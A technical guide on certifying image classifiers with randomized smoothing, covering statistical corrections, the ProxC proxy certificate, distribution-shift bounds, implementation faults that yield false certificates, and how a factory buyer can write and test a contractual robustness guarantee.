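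For this reason Cohen and colleagues call the share that CERTIFY reports an "approximate" certified accuracy, and they give a correction. Suppose CERTIFY returns the right class and a sufficient radius for *Y* of *N* test images. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

[ *Y*/*N* − α − √( 2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/*N* ) − ln(1/ρ)/(3*N*) ] / (1 − α).

Subtracting α removes the expected share of false certificates, and the next two terms allow for the chance of getting more than that. With α and ρ both at 0.001, the correction lowers the 49% on 500 images to 48.0%, and would lower the same figure on 10,000 images to 48.8%. This correction matters less than the sampling error. When Cohen and colleagues plotted the corrected and uncorrected figures together, the curves almost overlapped.

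That formula describes the test images themselves, whereas the factory wants to know the share in production. If it draws the images at random and uses fresh noise for each, one calculation covers both kinds of error. The tester computes the exact binomial lower bound *L* on the share of images that receive a correct certificate, and reports

(*L* − α) / (1 − α).

This works because a random image receives a certificate either correctly or, with probability at most α, by mistake. For 245 certificates on 500 images, *L* is 45.2% at 95% confidence, and the correction lowers it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Both formulas require independent noise for each image. If the tester reuses the same noise for every image, the false certificates can all occur together.

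A few false certificates have little effect on a share, but even one can invalidate some other statements. The vendor may claim that all 10,000 certificates are true, or the buyer may pick out the twenty brackets with the largest radii, which are the most likely to be too large by chance. These uses call for a union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one error is no more than the sum of the individual probabilities. To keep the total at 1% for 10,000 images, the tester sets α to one in a million for each. The rule holds even if the errors are not independent, and the stricter α barely reduces the certified radius.

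### Conformal risk control

Smoothing every bracket on the belt takes a lot of computation, and a faster substitute is useful only if someone controls how often it errs. The surrogate in *Accelerated Smoothing* overstated the radius for about a fifth of test images and understated it for up to about a third. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes ProxC (short for "proxy certificate"), a substitute with a controlled error rate. It approves or rejects the prediction for each image at one fixed radius.

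The two methods promise different things. Smoothing gives a pointwise guarantee:

for every image *x*, P[ the certificate for *x* is false ] ≤ α,

where only the noise is random. ProxC gives a marginal guarantee:

P[ ProxC approves the prediction, and an attack has changed it ] ≤ τ,

where the image is random as well, and so is the set of images used for calibration. The tolerated rate τ is 5% in most of the paper's experiments. On the factory's line, smoothing at α = 0.001 would allow up to 10 false certificates a day on average, whatever the brackets look like. ProxC at 5% would allow up to 500 false approvals a day if an attacker tampered with every image.

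The guarantee comes from conformal risk control, a general method for tuning a system so that its average error on future inputs stays below a chosen level. It needs a setting *s* that makes the system stricter as it rises, and *m* calibration inputs. Let *k*(*s*) be the number of calibration inputs on which the system errs at setting *s*. The method chooses the smallest *s* for which

( *k*(*s*) + 1 ) / ( *m* + 1 ) ≤ τ.

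The added 1 in the numerator counts the future input as an error. If the tester knew the future input too, they could choose the smallest *s* with an error rate of at most τ over all *m* + 1 inputs. If the inputs are exchangeable, the future input is equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of an error would be at most τ. Because the actual rule always counts the future input as an error, it can only give the same setting or a stricter one. With a tolerance of 5%, the system may err on up to 24 of 500 calibration images, and no setting can satisfy the rule with fewer than 19 images.

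### ProxC step by step

ProxC calibrates on clean images that need no labels, and then works as follows:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on each calibration image at the required radius.
2. Add noise once to each image, run the model, and record its score for the predicted class.
3. Count an image as a false approval if its score exceeds the threshold *s* but the full certificate failed. Choose *s* by conformal risk control.
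4. In use, determine the class by a vote over 50 noisy copies, add noise once more, and approve the prediction if the score exceeds *s*.

An attacked image is not exchangeable with clean ones, so step 3 needs a correction. Since each approval depends on a noisy copy, the formula from the smoothing proof limits how far an attack can raise its probability. To guarantee a rate of τ against perturbations up to radius *r*, the tester calibrates on clean images at the lower rate

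Φ( Φ⁻¹(τ) − *r*/σ ).

For τ = 5%, *r* = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, this is 1.6%, which allows 7 false approvals among 500 calibration images instead of 24. The limit applies to each image and, because it is a concave function, also to the average. Only the clean original has to be exchangeable with the calibration images. The attacker may know the model and the original image, but must not know the fresh noise or choose which originals arrive.

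The paper tested ProxC on 2,048 ImageNet images, with σ = 0.5 and a tolerance of 5%, and compared it with smoothing that used 2,000 runs per image. In the table, "certified" means that an image has a certificate, whether or not the predicted class is right. With the fallback, the system runs the full certificate whenever ProxC rejects an image.

| Radius | Certified by smoothing (2,000 runs) | Approved by ProxC alone (51 runs) | Measured false approvals | Average runs with fallback |
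|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.79% | 72.88% | 4.17% | 523 |
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 2.29% | 829 |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1.25% | 1,042 |
| 0.50 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 0.26% | 1,512 |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | none | – | – |

The run counts for the fallback are based on slightly different approval rates from those in the third column, for example 60% at radius 0.14 and 25% at radius 0.50.

At small radii, this saves a lot of time. Cohen and colleagues reported 110 seconds for 100,000 runs. At that speed, 51 runs on each of the day's 10,000 brackets would take about 9 minutes, while 2,000 runs on each would take about six hours. At radius 0.14, 48.5% of images were both correctly classified and approved by ProxC, while LipNeXt, the Lipschitz network, certifies 41.2% with a single run. But the LipNeXt figure is for a pointwise guarantee, so a buyer can't rank the two by these numbers alone.

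With the fallback at radius 0.14, the system accepted 72.35% of images, 2.29 points more than smoothing on its own. That difference equals the rate of false approvals. No certificate exists for the additional images, so the higher acceptance rate is not an improvement.

The tolerance is also a share of all images, including those that ProxC rejects. If 5% of all images were false approvals and ProxC approved 56%, about one approval in eleven would be false. A buyer who relies on approvals should ask for the rate of false approvals among approved images.

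The CIFAR-10 experiments also included test images attacked with a method designed to defeat smoothing. The average rate of false approvals stayed below 5% at every radius where calibration succeeded. A version of ProxC that draws 20,000 noise samples per calibration image works at larger radii. On ImageNet, with a denoiser and a larger classifier, it approved 38.9% at radius 0.75, where the standard version approved nothing. This version does need a union bound, because its single threshold relies on the confidence bounds for all calibration images at once.

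### Subgroups and the calibration set

A marginal guarantee does not limit the error in any particular group. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, the calibration target for clean images was 2.97% and the measured average was 2.80%. By class, false approvals ranged from 2.08% for dogs to 3.46% for trucks, and four of the ten classes exceeded the target. The spread was wider among approved images, where about 12% of approvals for cats and deer were false, compared with 4% for ships.

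This is a serious problem for the factory because only 2% of its brackets are defective. Under attack, ProxC could approve a false "sound" for every defective bracket and still be well within a 5% tolerance. The paper suggests computing a separate threshold for each class, but in use nobody knows the true class, and an attacker can change the predicted one. It is safer to calibrate once on defective brackets and once on sound ones, then apply the stricter threshold to every bracket. The guarantee then holds for each class. At radius 0.25, this requires at least 62 defective brackets for a tolerance of 5%, and about 6,000 for a tolerance of 0.1%.

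The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, whereas a factory calibrates once and keeps the result. The paper reports results for 500 calibration sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images each, with a target false-approval rate of 1.60%. The actual rate averaged 1.58%, but its standard deviation was 0.61 percentage points. Roughly 45% of sets that size lead to a rate above the target. With 5,000 images per set, the standard deviation fell to 0.26 points.

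The factory can check its threshold by freezing it and testing it on new images. If ProxC falsely approves 12 of 1,000 new images, the exact 95% upper bound on its false-approval rate for clean images is 1.9%. The smoothing formula then gives an upper bound of just under 6% on the rate under attacks of up to 0.25. This bound applies to the installed system, and its confidence level has the ordinary meaning.

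### When production changes

Instead of assuming that future inputs resemble the test inputs exactly, a tester can assume that they differ by a limited amount. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound a model's average loss over every distribution within a stated distance of the tested one. They use the Hellinger distance *h*, defined by

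*h*² = ½ ∫ ( √*p*(*z*) − √*q*(*z*) )² d*z*,

where *p* and *q* are the old and new densities of inputs with their labels. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

If the model's error rate was ε under the old distribution, their bound for the new error rate simplifies to

sin²( arcsin √ε + arccos(1 − *h*²) ),

as long as the two angles add up to no more than 90 degrees. The first angle represents the old error rate and the second the shift. The worst distribution consists of the same images as before in a different mix, with more of those that the model gets wrong. An error rate of 1% can rise to 2.9% at *h* = 0.05, to 5.7% at 0.1 and to 14% at 0.2.

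The bound applies to any loss with a known upper limit and requires no access to the model's internals. A tester can therefore count an image as an error if it is misclassified or lacks a certificate at the required radius. A certified accuracy of 49% could then fall to 35% at *h* = 0.1. Weber and colleagues also give a finite-sample version, which they computed at 99% confidence for networks as large as those used on ImageNet. They generated 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for CIFAR-10 and for a set of written reviews, and every measured error rate was within the bounds, usually by a clear margin.

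The method doesn't estimate *h*, so someone has to supply it. When only the mix of classes changes, *h* is easy to calculate. If the share of defective brackets rises from 2% to 10%, *h* is 0.127, and the bound allows an error rate of 1% to rise to 7.6%. That is pessimistic, because the bound also covers every other shift of the same size. At an overall error rate of 1%, the classifier can be wrong on at most half of the defective brackets, so a change in the mix alone can't raise the rate above 5%. If the vendor also reports results for each class, the factory doesn't need the bound in this case, because it can calculate the new overall rate directly. With an error rate of 10% on defective brackets, the new rate is 1.7%.

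Nobody can readily calculate *h* for a new lamp or camera, and Weber and colleagues call estimating it from data "largely an open problem". The distance can also be a poor measure of how much harder the new pictures are to classify. Suppose the sensor noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and a new lamp brightens every pixel by one level. The old and new distributions for pictures of the same bracket hardly overlap across 50,176 pixels, so *h* is practically 1 and the bound is useless, although the classifier may not be affected at all.

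In such cases *h* is an assumption, and a vendor who assumes a small shift will get a reassuring figure. The buyer should insist on choosing *h* or, better, test again after the change. ProxC's guarantee does not cover a shift in the clean images either. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* recommends recalibrating on a few recent images, which needs no labels but requires the full certificate for each image. It also points to weighted conformal methods that tolerate some departure from exchangeability.

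### Why the average certified radius misleads

Even with a representative sample, a vendor can summarise the results badly. One common summary, the average certified radius, is the mean of the radii certified for each test image, with misclassified images counted as zero. Sun and colleagues proved that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. They also surveyed ten papers that claimed state-of-the-art results with customised models, and found that seven based the claim on the average alone, without an improvement at every radius.

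On the factory's line, a program that always returns "sound" is right on 98% of brackets. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noise samples, each correctly classified bracket gets the largest possible radius, 0.95, so the average radius over all brackets is 0.93. A classifier that gets every bracket right, with 99% agreement among the noisy copies, averages only 0.57.

The ranking can also depend on the number of noise samples. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a balanced set with two classes, at σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One is useless because it always returns the same class, and the other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. With 50 noise samples per image, the useless classifier scores higher, 0.565 to 0.544. With 100 samples it scores lower, 0.750 to 0.756. With 200 it scores higher again, 0.913 to 0.909, and it stays ahead for all larger numbers of samples.

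This happens because Φ⁻¹ climbs steeply near 1. Raising the agreement on an easy image from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to the average as raising it on a hard image from zero to 76%. Training methods have exploited this, apparently by accident. Sun and colleagues did so deliberately by discarding the hard images partway through training and concentrating on the easy ones, and they obtained the highest average on CIFAR-10. The table shows results at σ = 0.5 and includes CAT-RS, the best earlier method by this measure.

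| Training method | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Hard images discarded | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The newer methods are better at large radii but classify fewer images correctly. In a factory, the hard images may be the ones that show hairline cracks, and a vendor who trains for a high average has a reason to neglect them.

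Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, with the best noise level for each. When sample sizes differ between tests, they recommend reporting the whole distribution of *p*_A. They use *p*_A to mean the share of an image's noisy copies that the base classifier gets right, estimated from many copies. One model is better than another at the same σ if, for every level from 50% to 100%, it has more images with *p*_A above that level. The buyer can also use this distribution to find certified accuracy at any radius *r*, which is the share of images with *p*_A above Φ(*r*/σ). The factory should ask for one such distribution for defective brackets and another for sound ones.

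## Implementation faults that produce false certificates

A vendor can test on representative images, report certified accuracy at every radius and still issue false certificates, because its program may report radii that the smoothing theorem doesn't support. The theorem assumes exact numbers, truly random noise and a base classifier that treats every noisy copy in the same way, and a program can violate any of these assumptions. A stricter α doesn't fix this, because α covers only the risk of an unlucky sample.

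### Rounding errors

The theorem relies on two nearby images having overlapping distributions of noisy copies. Most noisy copies of a bracket's image could also have come from a slightly altered version of it, so the votes at the original carry information about the votes at the altered image. If the distributions did not overlap, a base classifier could label every noisy copy of the original "defective" and every noisy copy of the altered image "sound", and sampling around the original would reveal nothing about the altered image.

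Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of every addition. When a program adds noise to a pixel, the rounded sum can take only certain values, which depend on the original pixel. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, calculated how much this reduces the overlap between the noisy values of two grey levels. At σ = 1, for nearly every grey level, they found another level at most two steps away where at least 1% of the first level's noisy values could not come from the second.

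For a single pixel value, 99% of the overlap remains. But if half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image behave this way, the chance that a noisy copy of one image could also be a noisy copy of the other is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million. Among 100,000 noisy copies, the chance that even one could have come from either image is about 2%.

Voráček and Hein built a classifier that exploits this and tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two classes. The standard procedure certified all 1,000 at radius 3 with α = 0.001, yet every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. In a related experiment, they raised 512 randomly chosen values in each image by one grey level, a change of length 0.09. This reduced the certified class's share of the vote from almost 100% to 20% or less.

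A vendor who has the test images in advance could sell a model that earns false certificates on those images and works normally on all others. This danger has been compared to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. One sign of such a model would be certified radii much larger on images the vendor has seen than on new ones from the same line.

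A buyer who seems to have found an adversarial example inside a certified radius should check that it did not arise by chance. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce an earlier report of such examples, and suspect that chance explains them. The earlier method apparently relied on a simple majority vote over noisy copies and refined each attack over many attempts, so some votes would have favored the wrong class by chance. To refute a certificate, the buyer needs to classify fresh noisy copies of the altered image and obtain a lower confidence bound above one half on the probability of the other class.

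### A sound procedure for images

The remedy uses the fact that digital images consist of whole grey levels. Voráček and Hein round each noisy image to whole levels before it reaches the model. The theorem allows this because the rounding step counts as part of the base classifier. However, the software that generates Gaussian noise makes rounding errors of its own, so they draw the rounded noise directly:

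1. For each whole number *j*, compute the probability that Gaussian noise rounds to *j*, which is the area under the bell curve between *j* − ½ and *j* + ½. Do this once, with as many digits as necessary.
2. Convert these probabilities into a table that divides the whole numbers from 0 to 2^64 − 1 into intervals, one for each noise value.
3. For each pixel, draw a random 64-bit whole number and look up its noise value in the table.
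4. Add the noise value to the pixel and limit the result to a fixed range.
5. If a draw falls exactly on the border between two intervals, where the table itself may be slightly off, count that noisy copy as a vote against the candidate class.

Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the overlap does not change. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the chance that any draw falls on a border is less than 4 in a million. The fixed range in step 4 can affect accuracy but not the validity of the certificate. A buyer can therefore send the noisy copies as ordinary image files, which hold only levels 0 to 255, as long as the deployed smoothed classifier applies the same range.

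The procedure adds almost no computing time if the tester uses the same noise for every image. With 100,000 copies, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds with shared noise, 9.82 with the standard procedure and 31.70 with fresh noise for each image. With 10,000 copies, certifying an ImageNet image took 8.67 seconds with shared noise, 8.65 with the standard procedure and 129 with fresh noise.

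Sharing noise across images does not invalidate an individual certificate, but a bound for the whole production line requires fresh noise for each image, so the factory should generate it. The factory's greyscale images have a third as many values as ImageNet's colour images, so 500 of them would take roughly seven hours at 10,000 copies each.

For ordinary networks, the sound and standard procedures gave nearly the same certificates. On 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, one network had a certified accuracy of 60.0% at radius 0.5 with the sound procedure and 60.2% with the standard one. Across three sets of CIFAR-10 networks, the results never differed by more than one percentage point at any radius. However, on a one-pixel example built to mislead, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 although the class changed at a distance of 0.82, while the sound procedure certified 0.6.

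Rounding is therefore unlikely to invalidate an honest vendor's certificates. But Voráček and Hein note that failing to find a counterexample for one model doesn't rule one out for the next. Since a sound procedure adds little overhead, a buyer has little reason to accept the standard one.

### Who controls the random numbers

Computers usually produce noise with a pseudo-random generator, which calculates a sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who knows the generator and the seed can compute all the noise. A vendor who has the seed before the test can tune the model to the noisy copies that the test will use, and the model's answers to those copies will then be no evidence of how it answers others.

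Voráček and Hein recommend a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no practical statistical test can distinguish from true randomness noticeably better than guessing. The usual generators in machine-learning software are designed mainly for speed. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, note that the default generator in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is a deliberately weakened cipher. They also found that tampered generators could produce incorrect certified radii and still pass standard randomness tests run on the minimum recommended amount of data, although tests on a million bits detected the tampering.

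The buyer or the auditor should therefore run the generator, choose the seed only after the vendor has delivered the final model, and keep the seed secret until the test is over. The vendor can then use it to reproduce every noisy copy and check the result.

Dahiya and colleagues also advise testing the finished Gaussian noise, not just the raw random bits, and suggest a sample of about 100,000 values. Two noise images at the factory's resolution contain that many. The standard deviation of each should be within about 1% of σ. This quick check would catch a wrong noise level but not subtle tampering.

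### Calls that affect each other

The confidence bound in CERTIFY assumes that the votes are independent draws with the same probability. Voráček and Hein state that the model's answer must therefore not depend on earlier inputs or outputs. Their example is a model that switches to another class after its first million calls. A certificate computed from the first 100,000 calls would no longer describe the model's behaviour after the switch.

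Ordinary software can break the condition by accident. To save computation, a service may store its answers and reuse them for similar-looking images. If 100,000 noisy copies lead to only 50 separate calculations, all with the result "defective", the evidence supports a radius of 0.28 at σ = 0.25, but CERTIFY will report 0.95. Reusing answers only for identical files does no harm, because random noisy copies practically never repeat. A system that retains information during a session, for example to adjust to the brightness of recent images, can also break the condition.

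Batch normalization, a common type of network layer, can also make the votes depend on one another. It rescales values inside the network by their mean and variance. According to the documentation page *layers normalization*, the layer uses stored averages in inference mode, but otherwise uses the mean and variance of the images processed together. Outside inference mode, each vote therefore depends on the other noisy copies in the batch. A certification program on GitHub prevents this by switching the network to inference (evaluation) mode before it draws any noise.

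The buyer can detect such links by sending the same noisy copies twice, the second time in a new session, in a different order and mixed with images of other brackets. A deterministic model should give each copy the same answer both times, except in a few near-ties where rounding can change the result. If the model is itself random, which the theorem permits, the buyer compares the total for each answer instead. The remedy is to turn off similarity caches, session memory and any learning during use, and to run the network in inference mode.

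### A different system in service

A certificate applies to the classifier that the tester ran, and the system on the belt may differ from it. It may not use smoothing at all. The GitHub code for Cohen and colleagues' method implements smoothing as a separate wrapper around the base classifier, and the user sets the noise level and the number of copies. A programmer who wants faster inspection can call the base classifier directly. Microsoft's code for denoised smoothing attaches the denoiser to the classifier as a separate network, so it is just as easy to leave out.

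If the wrapper is missing, the system responds faster, because it runs the base classifier once instead of a hundred times, and it never abstains. Suppose that in the certification test, the base classifier labeled 60% of a bracket's noisy copies "defective". With 100 copies and α = 0.001, PREDICT should abstain on this bracket about nine times in ten, while the base classifier would answer every time.

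The vendor may also keep the wrapper but use fewer noisy copies. If PREDICT still applies its test, the only result is more abstentions. If the vendor has replaced the test with a simple majority vote, an attacker can succeed inside the certified radius. For the cracked bracket with a radius of 0.57, a perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce the share of "defective" votes to 61%. A majority vote over 11 copies would then pass the bracket as sound more than one time in five, although the certificate is true. The vendor can fix this by using the same abstention rule in service, with a fixed number of copies.

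A correct radius can mislead if the vendor measured it on rescaled pixel values. Many systems subtract the average brightness from every pixel and divide by the standard deviation before the network's first layer. If that standard deviation is 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.57 on the rescaled values is only 0.14 on the original scale. Noise with σ = 0.25 on the rescaled values would have a standard deviation of 16 grey levels in the camera image instead of 64.

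Resizing causes a similar error. Suppose the camera takes 112 by 112 pixel images and the software enlarges them to 224 by 224 by turning each pixel into a block of four. A change of length 1 in the camera image then has length 2 after enlargement. If the vendor adds the noise after this step, a certified radius of 0.57 protects the camera image only against changes of length up to about 0.29. The buyer can avoid both errors by adding the noise to the camera's original files. All later processing then counts as part of the base classifier, so the radius applies to the image the camera took.

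### Compressed models and other computers

Vendors often compress a model after testing so that it runs on a small computer beside the belt. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, and pruning removes the least important ones. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, warn that the original certificates may not hold for the compressed model, and give a way to correct them:

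1. Store the seeds and the original model's answers from the first certification.
2. Recreate some of the same noisy copies and run the compressed model on them.
3. Count the disagreements and compute an upper confidence bound ζ on their true share.
4. Replace the radius with σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A − ζ), where *p*_A is the lower bound for the original model.

The correction assumes the worst case, in which every disagreement takes a vote from class A. The two error probabilities add, so setting each to 0.001 gives a total of 0.002. With 8-bit quantization or 10% pruning, the average ζ was between 0.6% and 1.0% of noisy copies. These are upper bounds from only 1,000 copies per image, so the true disagreement was probably lower. For the cracked bracket, a ζ of 1% would reduce the certified radius from 0.57 to 0.51.

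The method saves time because a share close to zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near a half. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, it cut certification of a quantized network from 2.91 hours to 0.71 at the same average radius. On ImageNet it saved only about a quarter of the time, from 53.9 hours to 40.6, and for some heavily pruned networks it was slower than certifying from scratch. The method is valid only if the vendor compressed the model without knowing the seeds. A factory that buys one compressed model should certify it from scratch. The method is more useful to a vendor who releases many versions.

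A model with identical weights may give different answers on different computers, because rounded sums depend on the precision and order of the additions. These vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, deliberately built digit classifiers that got 98.11% of test images right in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. They tested ten set-ups of deterministic verifiers, and none detected the network whose behaviour depended on numerical precision.

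A deterministic certificate therefore covers the network on the belt only if the verifier accounts for the arithmetic of the computer that runs it. This is easier with smoothing, because any rounding inside the model is part of the base classifier if the tester runs CERTIFY on the installed system with the same precision, library and batch size as in daily use.

### A checklist for the buyer

1. Record the model file's digital fingerprint, numerical precision, software versions, hardware and batch size, both for the test and for the belt. Investigate any difference.
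2. Generate the noise with a cryptographically secure generator and the whole-level table, using a seed chosen after delivery.
3. Measure the noise in the camera's own pixels. For σ = 0.25, the standard deviation should be about 64 grey levels.
4. Certify images that the vendor has never seen, and ask for an explanation if the radii are much smaller than the vendor's.
5. Send 1,000 noisy copies twice, in different sessions, orders and batches, and compare the answers one by one.
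6. Run the same 1,000 copies through the base classifier in the test system and on the belt. If more than a handful of answers differ, certify the belt's version from scratch. This comparison can expose a substituted model, but it can't prove which model answered a particular call.
7. Pass an image with a vote of about 60 to 40 through the belt system 20 times. With 100 noisy copies and α = 0.001, it should abstain about 18 times.
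8. Repeat the checks on the belt system after every software update, and occasionally without telling the vendor.

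## Writing the guarantee as a testable specification

Checks on the software and the noise ensure that a test measures the right system. The factory also needs a written guarantee specific enough for the test result to contradict, and "99.9% robust to noise" is too vague for that. Research offers buyers little guidance here, and Cullen and colleagues list the lack of clear criteria for judging certification schemes as one of the field's gaps.

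Suppose the factory worries about tampering, and the vendor offers a smoothed classifier with a certified accuracy of at least 60% at radius 0.5. The contract could state the promise like this:

1. The promise concerns the smoothed classifier in the delivered files, whose digital fingerprints appear in an annex, and all processing between the camera's file and the result.
2. It covers every change to the camera's 224-by-224-pixel image with an ℓ2 length below 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
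3. The noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.25 on the same scale, both in the test and on the belt.
4. The tester runs CERTIFY once per image, with 100 noisy copies to choose the class, 100,000 fresh ones to compute the bound, and α = 0.001.
5. An image is a success if CERTIFY returns the true class with a radius of at least 0.5. Any other outcome, including an abstention, is a failure.
6. After delivery, the buyer draws 1,000 defective and 1,000 sound brackets at random from several days and shifts. Two inspectors who have not seen the model's results decide the true class.
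7. The model passes if at least 627 images in each group are successes.
8. The buyer generates fresh noise for every image, from a seed chosen after delivery and kept secret until the test is over.
9. In daily use, the system votes over 100 noisy copies, abstains on at most 5% of brackets and misclassifies at most 1% of either kind.
10. The vendor has one attempt.
11. The buyer may repeat the test after any change to the model, σ, the software, the computer, the camera, the lighting or the product.

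### What goes wrong without each clause

If the contract names only the product, the vendor can replace the model with an update of the same name or run the base classifier on the belt without the vote. The fingerprints and the pipeline description rule out both.

A guarantee of "radius 0.5" could be trivial or impossible to meet, depending on the norm and the pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 255, the smallest possible change to a digital image is one level in one pixel, which has length 1, so every classifier has a certified radius of 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier could meet the guarantee for both sound and defective brackets.

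The certified radius also depends on the image size. Cohen and colleagues prove that averaging each block of four pixels turns a classifier for small images into one for images twice as wide and high, with exactly twice the certified radius. A vendor who is free to choose the resolution can therefore double the radius without improving the protection, because enlarging an image also doubles the length of every visible change to it.

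A guarantee about random disturbances needs to specify a noise distribution instead of a perturbation radius, including the standard deviation per pixel. Otherwise the vendor can test with noise too faint to see.

If the specification omits σ, the vendor can combine the best results of different classifiers. In Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the classifier with σ = 0.12 was right on 83% of images, and the one with σ = 1.00 certified 14% at radius 1.5. A vendor could quote both figures, even though the first classifier certified nothing at radius 0.5 or beyond and the second was right on only 47% of images. The vendor also can't safely adjust σ after training. In the same experiments, certified accuracy fell when the noise level in training differed from the level in use, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

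Specifying the number of noise samples mostly protects the vendor. With 100 samples, every model would fail a test at radius 0.5, and with 1,000, good brackets would often fail to be certified. A vendor who measured 65% with 100,000 samples should insist that the buyer use as many.

A vendor can raise its reported score by excluding abstentions. Suppose CERTIFY returns the right class with a large enough radius on 540 of 1,000 images, returns a wrong class or too small a radius on 310, and abstains on 150. The certified accuracy is 54%, but excluding the abstentions raises it to 540 of 850, or 63.5%.

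The contract must set a separate limit on abstentions in daily use, since somebody has to inspect those brackets by hand. At 12%, the abstention rate in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet test with 100 noisy copies, the factory would have 1,200 brackets a day to inspect. The contract must also limit errors, because reducing abstentions can increase them. In the same test, raising the number of copies to 10,000 removed most abstentions, but wrong answers rose from 23% to 30%, while correct ones rose only from 65% to 69%.

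The clause on test images prevents the vendor from training on them or choosing easy ones. Scoring the two groups separately exposes a program that labels every bracket the same, because it would score zero on one group.

If the inspectors mislabel 3% of the brackets, a model with a true certified accuracy of 65% scores about 63%, and its chance of reaching 627 successes drops from 94% to about 60%. The contract should therefore say how the parties will settle disputed labels. They should settle them before anyone sees the model's answers, because otherwise each side will dispute only the labels that hurt its case.

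### Deriving the pass mark

The pass mark applies to each group separately. For defective brackets, the promise is about the true certified accuracy *q*, the share of all defective brackets from this line that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and would still label correctly after any change shorter than 0.5. The test on 1,000 defective brackets instead estimates *s*, the probability that CERTIFY reports a success on a randomly drawn defective bracket.

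A randomly drawn bracket has the promised property with probability *q*. Even if CERTIFY succeeded on every such bracket, they would contribute no more than *q* to *s*. With probability 1 − *q* the bracket lacks the property, and CERTIFY then reports a success by mistake with probability at most α. Together,

*s* ≤ *q* + (1 − *q*)α,

and solving for *q* gives

*q* ≥ (*s* − α) / (1 − α).

At α = 0.001, a success rate of 62% implies a certified accuracy of at least 61.96%.

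Now suppose the model falls just short of the promise, with *q* a hair below 60%. Its success rate *s* is then at most 60.04%. Because the brackets and the noise are independent, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution with a mean of about 600 and a standard deviation of 15.5. If the buyer tolerates a 5% risk of accepting such a model, the pass mark is the lowest count that the model would reach with a probability of 5% or less:

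P[ Bin(1000, 0.6004) ≥ 626 ] = 5.2%

P[ Bin(1000, 0.6004) ≥ 627 ] = 4.6%

The pass mark is therefore 627. It would be 626 if CERTIFY never issued a false certificate, so the allowance for α adds one bracket. With α = 0.05 it would add 20, raising the pass mark to 646, because a model at 60% could then have a success rate of 62%.

The contract contains two error rates that people easily confuse. The 0.1% is the chance of a false certificate for one image, and the 5% is the chance of accepting a model that is just below the promised level.

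### The buyer's risk and the vendor's risk

The table compares the pass mark of 627 with two other rules. One requires 600 successes, which a buyer might think fairer because the vendor promised 60%. Under the other, the model fails only if the test gives strong evidence, again at the 5% level, that its success rate is below 60%. The first column is the rate at which CERTIFY succeeds over many brackets.

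| True success rate | Chance of passing at 574 (vendor gets the benefit of the doubt) | Chance of passing at 600 (result taken at face value) | Chance of passing at 627 (buyer gets the benefit of the doubt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 66% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 96% | 51% | 4% |
| 62% | 99.9% | 91% | 34% |
| 63% | over 99.9% | 98% | 59% |
| 64% | over 99.9% | over 99% | 81% |
| 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 94% |

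The buyer's risk is the chance of accepting a model that falls short of the guarantee, and the vendor's risk is the chance that a model that meets it fails the test. With a pass mark of 627 out of 1,000 images, the buyer's risk is below 5%, but a model with a true success rate of 62% on brackets has a 66.3% chance of failing. If the true rate is 65%, the vendor's risk falls to 6%. No pass mark can make both risks small for a model at 62%, because 1,000 images are too few to tell 62% from 60% reliably.

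This is fair if the vendor knows the rule before signing, because the vendor can promise less. If it promises 57%, the pass mark is 597, and the model with a true rate of 62% reaches it 94% of the time. The parties can instead pay for a larger test, but that would clearly cost more than promising slightly less. To keep both risks at 5% when the promise is 60% and the true rate is 62%, they would need about 6,700 brackets in each group, which is more than a month's output of defective ones.

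Requiring a pass in both groups doesn't increase the buyer's risk, since a model that doesn't meet the guarantee in one group still has to pass the test for that group. But it does increase the vendor's risk. A model with a 65% success rate in each group passes both tests about 88% of the time.

Extra attempts shift risk back to the buyer. If a model at 62% is tested up to three times, each time with new brackets, it has a 71% chance of passing at least once. For a model just below 60%, three attempts raise the chance of passing from 4.6% to 13%. If the parties want to allow a second attempt, they can raise the pass mark to 632 for both attempts, which keeps the buyer's total risk below 5%. The second test needs new brackets because a vendor who learns which images failed can train the model on them.

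### What the test costs

Each bracket takes 100,100 runs of the model, so each group of 1,000 takes about 100 million runs. At the speed Chen and colleagues measured, that is 32 hours of computing per group.

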